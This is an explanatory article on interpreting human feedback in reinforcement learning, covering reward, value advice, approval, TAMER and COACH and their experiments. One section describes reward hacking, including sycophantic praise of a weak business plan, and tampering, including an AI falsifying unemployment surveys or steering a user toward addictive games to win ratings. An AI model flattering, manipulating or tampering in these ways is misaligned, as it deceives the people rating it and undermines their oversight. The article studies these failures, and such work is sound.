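# Human approval and value advice compared with scalar reward as training signals

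## What a human's feedback number can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a number that scores its behaviour. The number often comes from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance, such as the scoring rules of a video game. People can also supply it by pressing a button or rating an answer, and developers have trained robots, game-playing programs and chatbots this way. A person's number is harder to interpret than a formula's, because someone who presses "good" may mean either that something good has just happened or that the agent has just made a choice that will turn out well. A learning algorithm has to treat these two meanings differently.

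Human judgement is attractive because people can give it without the technical skill needed to write a formula or the ability to demonstrate the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the human trainer to a sports coach, whose comments improve a professional athlete's performance even though the coach could not match it.

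### The basic vocabulary

At each step the agent is in some state, meaning whatever information about its surroundings bears on the decision. It picks an action, the surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number for what happened at that one step. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the state is the image on the screen (or the last few images), the actions are the moves the player's character can make, and the reward is the points the game awards. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance.

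Most actions in *Montezuma's Revenge* earn no points, including many that the agent must take to reach the next points. The agent is therefore trained to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, here one play of the game. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count towards that sum. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on. All rewards count equally when γ is 1, and only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0.

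The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return when the policy picks the first action as well. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would get on average from that state. All three depend on the policy. Under the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return, V(s) is the value of the best action, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage.

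### Two steps from a goal

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, two steps from a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and γ = 1. If the agent walks straight to the goal, it takes two steps and its return is 8. If it first steps away and then walks straight to the goal, it takes four steps and its return is 6. Yet the first step earns the same reward, −1, in both cases.

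| What the number states | Step towards the goal | Step away | Choice of a learner that looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| Value under optimal play | 8 | 6 | Towards |
| Advantage under optimal play | 0 | −2 | Towards |
| Bare ranking (any scale) | 1 | 0 | Towards |

A person watching this agent could honestly give the numbers in any row of the table as feedback. With three of the rows, a learner can choose well just by comparing the two numbers. With the reward row, it must learn from experience that one path reaches the 10 sooner than the other, and carry that information back to the first step. It can do this with any reasonable discount factor. At γ = 0.9, for example, the two returns are 7.1 and about 3.9. At γ = 0 both are −1, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the paths.

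TAMER is an early method that learns from a trainer's praise and blame and picks whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains that TAMER ends with a bad policy if the trainer's numbers are really rewards, because it was designed for feedback that already takes the future into account.

The opposite mistake, in which the trainer enters values and the learner adds them up as rewards, also does damage. The direct route then collects 8 for the first step and 9 for the second, 17 in all. But an agent that steps forward and then back collects 8 and then 7, so it returns to its starting point with 15. It can repeat this indefinitely, and its total grows each time. Optimal advantages happen to still favor the direct route when misread as rewards in this corridor, since that route totals 0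 and each step back subtracts 2.

### Which reading fits people

Choosing how to interpret the number is therefore part of the learning algorithm, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists this choice among the main challenges of learning from human evaluation. Researchers broadly agree that a trainer's number usually isn't a reward. According to *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, the human teacher knows the task and so already weighs the long-term consequences of each action. Among the methods the paper surveys, TAMER in effect treats the number as a value under optimal play, policy shaping treats it as a "right" or "wrong" label on the action, and COACH treats it as an advantage.

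The label reading is the most modest, and it can handle human error simply. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes one such method, which assumes that the trainer is correct with some fixed probability. Suppose this probability is 0.8 and the trainer labels the same action "right" three times. If the labels are independent and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the odds that it is right are now 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1.

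Under the advantage reading, the same action can deserve different numbers at different times. Suppose a beginner in the corridor tosses a coin for the first step and then walks straight to the goal. Its average return is 7, so a first step forward has an advantage of +1 and a first step back −1. Once the beginner has learned to always step forward, the advantage of doing so is 0. A trainer whose praise tracks advantage will praise the step warmly at first and then stop mentioning it, as teachers of people often do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) proposes the advantage as a good model of human feedback for similar reasons. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agrees that such feedback is mathematically distinct from reward, but it relies on the 2017 paper for this and adds no new evidence. *Widening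 the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead always compares an action with the one the learner currently estimates to be best, so "good" means an advantage of zero and "bad" a negative one, much as in the table.

### Value advice

The clearest example of feedback that means value comes from an experiment without human trainers. In *Reinforcement learning with value advice*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) give an agent limited access to an oracle that can state the expected return of any action in any state, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. In the corridor, the oracle's answers would be 8 and 6. The agent has to derive its own policy from such answers.

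The RLAdvice algorithm builds on DAgger, an imitation method. A learner that simply copies an expert sees only the states the expert visits. When it makes a small mistake, it lands in a state it has never seen, where it is likely to make a larger one. DAgger deals with this by letting the learner act, collecting the expert's answers for the states the learner reaches, adding them to the training data and training again. Value advice gives the learner more information than a recommended action would. "Step forward" conveys only the direction, whereas values of 8 and 6 also show that a mistake here loses 2. A learner that cannot get everything right can use this difference to decide which mistakes matter.

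Daswani and colleagues tested RLAdvice on three games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games. Their oracle was UCT, a planning program that estimates the value of an action by simulating many possible continuations. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* reports that such planners scored far above the best learned agents of the time, but used information unavailable to human players and ran orders of magnitude too slowly to play in real time. A learner trained on the planner's values might keep some of its skill without the delay.

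The oracle also serves a theoretical purpose. Daswani points out in his doctoral thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, that an agent in a large environment must explore systematically to find a compact representation of what it sees, but needs such a representation to explore systematically. Access to the true values during training removes this circular dependency, so the learner can concentrate on representing those values. None of this tests whether a person could act as the oracle, and few people could say whether a move in a video game is worth 6 points or 7 over the rest of the game.

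### Approval

People are better able to say which of two moves they would prefer, and approval requires only that. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval by a single condition: of two actions in a given state, the one the overseer (the person who gives the feedback) would prefer the agent to take gets the higher number. In the corridor, 8 and 6 satisfy this condition, as do 1 and 0, or 100 and −5. Value advice is therefore a special case of approval in which the size of the number is meaningful as well as the order. Both take long-term consequences into account.

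With approval feedback, the overseer has to look ahead instead of the learner. In their proofs, Uesato and colleagues assume the overseer knows the environment well enough that taking the most approved action at every step also maximises the true return. Anyone can meet that standard in a corridor environment, but a manager ranking hiring decisions or a patient ranking treatments may well rank them wrongly. A learner that uses only approval can't discover the mistake from later rewards.

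An overseer also has to decide what future behaviour to assume when judging an action. If the shortest way home runs along the edge of a cliff, it is the best route for a perfect walker, but a clumsy one would do better to take the detour inland. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect the value of an action given the learner's current policy, including its mistakes, although the artificial overseer in their own experiments approximated values under optimal play. They concede that people may find it unnatural to apply a standard that shifts as the learner improves, a difficulty that the advantage reading also raises.

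### Approval before the act and after it

An overseer can approve of an action before or after the agent carries it out. Suppose an office assistant program writes to suppliers. In what Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval, the program describes a proposed email to its manager, the manager scores the proposal, and the program sends the email only after that. A designer may add a rule that the program does nothing if the score is too low. More commonly, the program sends the email first and the manager scores it afterwards.

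Scoring an action before it happens is more secure than scoring it afterwards, because an action that has not yet happened cannot interfere with its own score, even if it would break the scoring system once taken. Earlier actions can still interfere, as when an email that misled the manager last week affects this week's scores. The order also affects what the manager knows. A score given before the act has to rest on a prediction. A score given afterwards may still be a prediction, if the manager reads the email as soon as it is sent, or it may rest on the outcome, such as an angry reply from the supplier. Approval after the act can therefore be either kind of judgement, so it helps to know how much of the outcome the overseer had seen.

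Surveys of the field have no standard category for approval given before an action. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) divides what a teacher conveys during a task into guidance, which concerns future actions, and feedback, which concerns past ones. Feedback either evaluates an action or corrects it by indicating the right one. Human-in-the-loop approval comes before the action, like guidance, but evaluates it, like feedback. It requires a person to be on hand at every step while the agent waits. Uesato and colleagues consider it impractical for that reason and use it mainly to motivate decoupling, in which the agent learns from feedback on an action chosen independently of the one it takes.

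### Looking one step ahead, and gaming the signal

Training each action only on its own feedback, with no credit from later steps, is called myopic optimisation. A designer can do this by taking a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, replacing reward with approval and setting the discount factor γ to 0. The resulting behaviour need not be short-sighted, because the human can consider later consequences when giving approval. For example, a driver in a strange town can reach the station without thinking beyond the next turn if, at each junction, they take the turn that a local passenger rates best for getting there. If the passenger rated only how pleasant each street was, the driver might never arrive.

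Any feedback signal, whatever it means, can reward the wrong thing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The paper distinguishes single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action is enough, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps, all necessary and none sufficient alone. Its example of the single-step kind is sycophancy, as when a chatbot assures a user that a weak business plan is excellent and the user gives it top marks. In a multi-step case, a builder might persuade a client to leave the wiring off the inspection checklist, and later put in cheap wiring. The shorter checklist gains the builder nothing if the wiring is sound, and the cheap wiring would fail a full inspection, but together they bring a good report and a larger profit.

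The distinction matters for approval because myopic optimisation affects only one of the two. A learner that gets no credit from later steps has no incentive to shorten the checklist for the sake of the wiring, and would shorten it only if the client approved of the shorter list itself. It still has a strong incentive to flatter, because flattery earns approval immediately.

Some hacks exploit blind spots in the feedback mechanism without changing it, while tampering changes the mechanism itself. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an AI system that manages an economy and alters the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same. Manipulation instead changes the overseer's beliefs or preferences. In another example from the paper, a personal assistant program steers its user towards addictive games, because a user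 who wants little else is easy to satisfy and gives high ratings.

Kumar and colleagues count both as tampering, since in both the agent influences the process that produces its feedback. But the two need different defences. An engineer can lock the scale in a cabinet or run the scoring program on a separate machine, but neither measure protects a person who has to read what the agent writes to judge it. Asking for approval before the act does not protect the person either, because the proposal itself can mislead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that even a one-step learner still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well, whether or not it will.

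## TAMER: praise and blame for each action

With TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person teaches an agent by pressing one key when it does something good and another when it does something bad. Its inventors, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, wanted people who cannot program to be able to use it. The agent gets no reward from the task itself, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) leaves the trainer to weigh long-term effects, so the agent seeks only the highest immediate feedback.

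### From key press to action

At every time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step. If not, it learns nothing from the silence, because the trainer may be satisfied with the agent or may have stopped paying attention.

When the trainer presses a key, the program has to work out which action the press was about. This is easy in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already done something else by the time a person reacts. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore spread the praise or blame from each press over several recent actions. For Mountain Car, they assumed that a press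 referred to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely.

Suppose a press arrives just as a step ends. That step began 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for a human to have reacted to it, so it gets no credit. The step before it, which ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, overlaps the 0.4-second range by 0.1 seconds and gets a quarter of the credit. The two steps before that lie wholly inside the range and get three-eighths each.

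Next, the program updates a model that predicts the trainer's feedback from features of the state and the action. In Tetris, these features describe how a placement would change the board. If the model predicts 0.4 for the actions that share the credit and the trainer's press counts as 1, the error is 0.6, and the program adjusts the model to predict a higher number for similar actions. This is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to labelled examples. The model lets the agent apply the trainer's judgement to positions that the trainer has never given feedback on.

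Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. A few minutes of key presses rarely bring the predictions up to their true size, but any model that ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer produces the same behaviour. TAMER therefore only has to learn the ranking, which is all the definition of approval requires.

The agent also does not experiment deliberately, as most reinforcement learning algorithms must. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the feedback the agent predicts for it eventually drops below that for some other action, and the agent tries that one instead. This works as long as the trainer recognises bad actions. If the trainer doesn't know that an action is good, the agent may need some other reason to try it.

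Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a model that keeps adjusting to new feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* points out that TAMER still assumes the feedback an action deserves does not depend on the learner's current policy.

### Tetris, Mountain Car and Bowling

Nine people trained Tetris agents in the 2009 experiments. They knew nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of actual training. By their third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. The fastest-learning comparable program that used the game's score cleared about 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games.

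Other programs eventually scored far higher than TAMER. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the best of the previous generation, learned nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further. Human feedback therefore made learning much faster but led to a lower final score. The comparison slightly favors TAMER because Knox and Stone reported each person's third training run, after two runs of practice.

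Mountain Car gave a less dramatic result. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty episodes, and Knox and Stone compared the last two of each person's agents with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that lost one point for every time step before the car reached the top. One version of Sarsa was tuned for the best total after 3 episodes, and another for the best total after 20. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second until it caught up after five episodes. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

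These early agents used simple linear models with features chosen by hand. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that the method could handle tasks with much more complex states, and tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*, at which several of the best learning algorithms of the time had failed. Nine people trained agents, and 15 minutes of training was enough to produce successful ones. In most cases the agent went on to play better than its trainer, which was possible because the agent's performance is limited by how well the trainer judges play, not by how well the trainer plays.

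### Adding up praise

TAMER uses a discount factor of γ = 0. If a designer instead treats the trainer's key presses as ordinary reward, the agent may go back and forth, as it did in the corridor when it added up values.

Suppose three cells, A, B and Goal, lie in a row. The trainer gives +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, and reaching the goal ends the episode. A one-step learner always prefers +1 to −0.5, so it walks straight to the goal. With γ = 0.9, a learner that adds up the feedback gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the same walk. But if it shuttles between A and B forever, it gets

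1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²),

which is about 2.9.

The mistake happens at B. Stepping into the goal gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. Stepping back gives a reward of −0.5 but returns the agent to A, where the walk to the goal is again worth 1.9. Turning back is therefore worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.21, even if the agent does it only once. In general, turning back is worth more than stepping into the goal when −0.5 + γ(1 + γ) is greater than 1, which is true when γ is above about 0.82.

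| Strategy from A | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Shuttle between A and B | 1.27 | 2.89 | 25.38 |

To stop the shuttling, the reward for the last step would have to exceed about 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and about 24.6 at γ = 0.99, and no finite reward would be large enough at γ = 1. A harsher punishment for stepping back works better. If that step had a reward of −1, the rewards in each round trip would sum to zero before discounting, and shuttling would not beat the direct walk at any discount factor. But a trainer who only wants to say "good" and "not so good" has no reason to balance the numbers like this.

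Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). A positive circuit is a loop of actions that earns more praise than blame each time round. Such loops are likely because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone found that of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive feedback than negative and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than blame even though their agents could not clear 10 lines a game.

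### How far ahead should the agent look?

Earlier projects that trained agents on human feedback had used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.99, mostly lower than is usual in reinforcement learning. Even the project that used 0.99 discounted future feedback steeply, because its time steps were only 5 milliseconds long. Feedback one second in the future was weighted by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Nobody had pointed out this pattern of low discount factors or tested whether it mattered.

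Knox and Stone first reused the feedback from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They fitted a model to each person's key presses, treated its predictions as reward, and let a reinforcement learning agent practise for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. All 19 models produced agents with the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five went in circles.

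The agents were learning, since with all 19 models the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many also performed well at first and got worse with practice, as one would expect if they took time to discover the loops. However, the original trainers had given their feedback to one-step learners, and they might have taught differently if their agents had looked further ahead.

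In the second experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, taught a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each worker trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and could see how it responded and adjust their feedback. The agent updated its plan about 40 times between moves, so it almost always did what was best according to the feedback so far. Any failure therefore probably came from the objective set by the discount factor, not from slow learning. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

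Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. The researchers published the success rates as a chart, but their significance tests imply that the robot reached the goal all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

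Trainers did adapt to some extent. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) report that everyone in the γ = 0 group gave mostly positive feedback, as did 5 of 8 trainers at γ = 0.7. Most trainers at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group noticed that the robot hardly responded to praise and that only punishment worked. Within each group, the agents that never reached the goal had the trainers with the highest ratios of praise to punishment.

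Yet the adaptation was rarely enough. The researchers found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 trainers' feedback models, including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished. The trainers who avoided the problem had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment, which would be an odd ratio to require of someone teaching a pupil who is doing well.

### Praise as a message

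People may leave these loops open because they don't think of praise as something to collect. The idea that it is has a long history in psychology. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the tendency of organisms to repeat what is positive and avoid what is negative to gravity in physics, because it is so fundamental to psychological theory. On that view, a teacher's praise is a reward, and the pupil learns to behave in ways that bring more of it. But praise can also be a message that the pupil did the right thing, and once the pupil has understood the message, hearing it again adds nothing.

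In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) turned these two views into mathematical models of what a teacher expects from a learner. In one, the learner maximises reward, as in standard reinforcement learning. In the other, which is based on research into how people communicate their intentions, the learner takes feedback as a comment on the action. The researchers then had people train a virtual animal, giving feedback on isolated actions in the first experiment and while the animal learned over time in the second. Both experiments favoured the action-feedback model.

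Loops show why the distinction matters. In the row of three cells, a teacher who expected the learner to add up praise would check that no round trip had a positive total, and would raise the punishment for a backward step from 0.5 to 1. A teacher who was commenting on each step could give +1 for a forward step and −0.5 for a backward one without checking the total, since the signs alone are enough to show which way to go. A learner that adds up the second teacher's numbers will exploit a loop the teacher didn't know about. The 35 positive circuits in Knox and Stone's grid are what one would expect from teachers who comment on each step.

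*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, again compared the two hypotheses and favoured communication. This supports TAMER's basic assumption that a press is a label on an action. It doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a teacher can clearly communicate a mistaken judgement.

### Removing the reward for delay

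When an agent maximizes summed praise in these tasks, it is penalized for reaching the goal because the praise ends there. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried removing this penalty by making the task continuing. They kept the same grid, but a robot that reached the goal went straight back to the start and could keep earning praise. In the three-cell example, an agent that always walks forward would then get +1 at every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, while shuttling would still be worth about 2.9.

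This change also makes a trainer's tendency to give positive feedback harmless, at least in theory. If a trainer adds 1 to every piece of feedback in a continuing task with γ = 0.9, every policy's discounted return rises by 10, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends at the goal, adding 1 favours whichever policy takes longest to get there.

The new version of the experiment had between 20 and 23 trainers at each discount factor (γ). This time, giving weight to future reward did not hurt performance until γ reached 1. The robot reached the goal five times within 300 steps for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. At discount factors up to 0.9, agents whose trainers gave proportionally more praise were now more successful, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

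The learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, fits a model of the feedback as TAMER does, but then plans ahead using the model's predictions as rewards. (Some later work, such as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), calls both versions TAMER.) VI-TAMER plans by repeatedly updating its estimate of every cell's value, which is practical with 30 cells but not in a large environment. Knox and Stone therefore tested a variant that explores possible futures from the agent's current position, and so mostly updates nearby cells.

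With this variant, too much praise became a problem again. The robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. This is probably because all values start at zero, and mostly positive feedback raises the value of any cell the agent evaluates while planning. Nearby cells gain value while distant ones remain at zero, so the agent stays where it is. Switching to a continuing task therefore solves the problem only when the agent can plan thoroughly.

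### The work left to the trainer

The same experiments also measured a disadvantage of one-step learning. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the route and put an obstacle on it, two cells before the goal. Another route led to the same goal, but the trainers could give no further feedback. Of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99, 9 reached the goal within 100 steps. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at 0 or 0.7.

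In another test, the researchers started the agents from ten cells off the best route. Agents trained with higher discount factors reached the goal more often, and 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 reached it from all ten cells. The agents with higher discount factors may also have visited more of these cells during training, so the test does not isolate the effect of looking ahead. Both results still fit the idea that the far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was, while the one-step agents had mainly learned which way to turn in each cell.

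A TAMER agent thus depends on its trainer for all foresight. The trainer has to recognize that a detour will help later, then praise its first step and each later step that the model cannot predict from earlier examples. Knox and Stone describe this as forcing the trainer to micromanage. A far-sighted learner could in principle learn from feedback given only at the goal, and might then find a better route than any the trainer had in mind. Some later designs deliberately keep one-step learning despite this limitation, as a safety measure.

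The burden on the trainer is manageable in Tetris, where a person can see at a glance that a piece has left an awkward gap. It is much heavier when an action's effects are hidden or slow to appear. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone left open how TAMER would have to change for tasks in which the trainer cannot judge an action within moments of seeing it.

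## COACH: feedback that changes as the learner improves

TAMER interprets a key press as a judgment of an action that doesn't depend on how often the agent has done it before. Professional animal trainers, however, learn to change their feedback as the animal improves. They praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, praise large improvements more than small ones, and reward a half-right action only until the animal can do better, after which they discourage it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, James MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether untrained people also judge an action relative to what the learner has been doing. They then built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), to learn from such feedback.

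### The same detour, praised and scolded

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a needlessly long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50. Labels at the negative end included scolding and a mild electric shock, and those at the positive end included praise and treats.

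Each worker watched three walks, in which the dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. In the first two walks, the dog behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the third walk, where the dog's behaviour was identical for all groups.

As an example of the advantage reading, suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest clean route 8. The detour's advantage is then 6 minus the worth of the dog's usual route.

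| Dog's usual route | Advantage of the detour (invented values) | Mean feedback from workers | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +4 | +9.8 | +24 |
| The detour | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest clean route | −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

The workers tended to praise the detour after bad behaviour and scold it otherwise, whereas a fixed reward or a fixed value would give it the same number in every row. The first group's feedback differed clearly from that of each of the others (p < 0.01). Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but not why the same step earned praise in one group and scolding in the others after the same number of walks.

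However, the advantage does not fit the whole table. If feedback equalled the advantage, a dog that always takes the detour would get no feedback, yet those dogs got the lowest average score. The difference between the last two groups was also not statistically significant. Perhaps the workers were partly comparing the detour with the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach. They may also have been annoyed with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback. The study is good evidence that the learner's past behaviour affects human feedback, but weaker evidence that the feedback equals the advantage. The paper does not report how many workers took part.

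### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

COACH adapts a common type of reinforcement learning algorithm called actor-critic. The actor is the policy, whose adjustable parameters θ set the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The critic uses rewards to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, which is an estimate of its advantage. After each action, the algorithm updates the parameters:

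θ ← θ + α · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is a small learning rate, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. On average, these updates follow the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest.

If the trainer's number f already is an advantage, the algorithm needs no critic. COACH puts f where the advantage was:

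θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

For the coin-tossing beginner in the corridor, a step forward has an advantage of +1. With α = 1 and a softmax, a standard way of turning parameters into probabilities, a single feedback of +1 raises the probability of stepping forward from 50 to 73 per cent. The beginner's average return is now 7.46, so the next step forward has an advantage of only 8 − 7.46 = 0.54. Positive feedback shrinks as the beginner learns to step forward, and f = 0 leaves the policy unchanged.

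The feedback doesn't have to be an exact advantage. The trainer can add any amount that depends only on the state, because its effects on the different actions cancel out on average:

Σ π(a|s) · v(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = v(s) · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = v(s) · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions, whose probabilities always add up to 1. A trainer who gives the values 8 and 6 therefore teaches the beginner the same thing on average as one who gives +1 and −1, although the larger values make individual updates more erratic. In both cases, MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would improve. The proof requires feedback that matches the learner's current policy. Since trainers cannot see the policy, they must estimate it by watching the agent.

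TAMER and COACH can respond differently to the same feedback on the virtual dog's routes. Suppose an agent that usually walks through the green squares tries the detour and gets +4. TAMER adopts the detour, and the trainer stops giving feedback once it is routine. TAMER doesn't learn from the absence of feedback, so it still predicts 4 for the detour. If the agent then tries the shortest route, the trainer gives +2, the improvement over the detour. TAMER goes back to the detour because 4 is more than 2. With COACH, the +2 makes the shortest route more likely, and the trainer starts to give the detour negative feedback as the agent's average improves.

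### Assigning praise to past actions

People react late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and they comment on only some of the agent's actions. COACH corrects for the delay by matching each piece of feedback to the action taken d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one comment can affect several of them. At each step, the trace e changes as follows, where the action and state are those from d steps ago:

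e ← λ · e + ∇ log π(a|s)

The update then uses the whole trace, θ ← θ + α · f · e. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old actions fade from the trace. At λ = 0, feedback affects only one action.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. The delay d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action one second older than the most recent eligible one got about 21 per cent as much credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action one minute older got about 83 per cent as much. The trainer could therefore use +4 to praise a whole sequence of actions.

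With that button, the trainer could use a lure, a method borrowed from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. It learned this and four other behaviours in less than two minutes each, including time spent checking them. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the cylinder task and another that required going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The experiment had one trainer, who knew the algorithm well.

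### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

The researchers used a simulation to control exactly what the feedback meant. An agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth +5, and six cells on the direct path each gave a reward of -1. A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three types of feedback. Task feedback gave only these rewards. Action feedback also gave +1 for each move that matched an optimal policy. Improvement feedback gave the advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers tested COACH, TAMER and Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates long-term values from rewards) with each type of feedback, running each combination 99 times.

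Each learner did well with the feedback it was designed for. COACH did badly with task feedback at λ = 0, because the reward for reaching the goal could not affect earlier moves, but it learned reasonable behaviour at λ = 0.9. With improvement feedback, 29 per cent of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 episodes. That figure probably overstates TAMER's weakness, because the simulation used a simplified version that added a fifth of each feedback number to a running total instead of correcting a prediction.

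Ishaan Shah, David Halpern and colleagues later looked for one learner that could handle all three meanings. Their paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proposes E-COACH (Episodic COACH), which removes the fading from the trace and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ:

θ ← θ + α · γᵗ · f · e

The original COACH does not discount feedback. Suppose one path yields 4 now and 10 a step later, and another yields 10 now. With a discount factor of γ, the first path is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, which means γ must be above 0.6. According to Shah and colleagues, COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it can choose the first path even when the task's γ is below 0.6.

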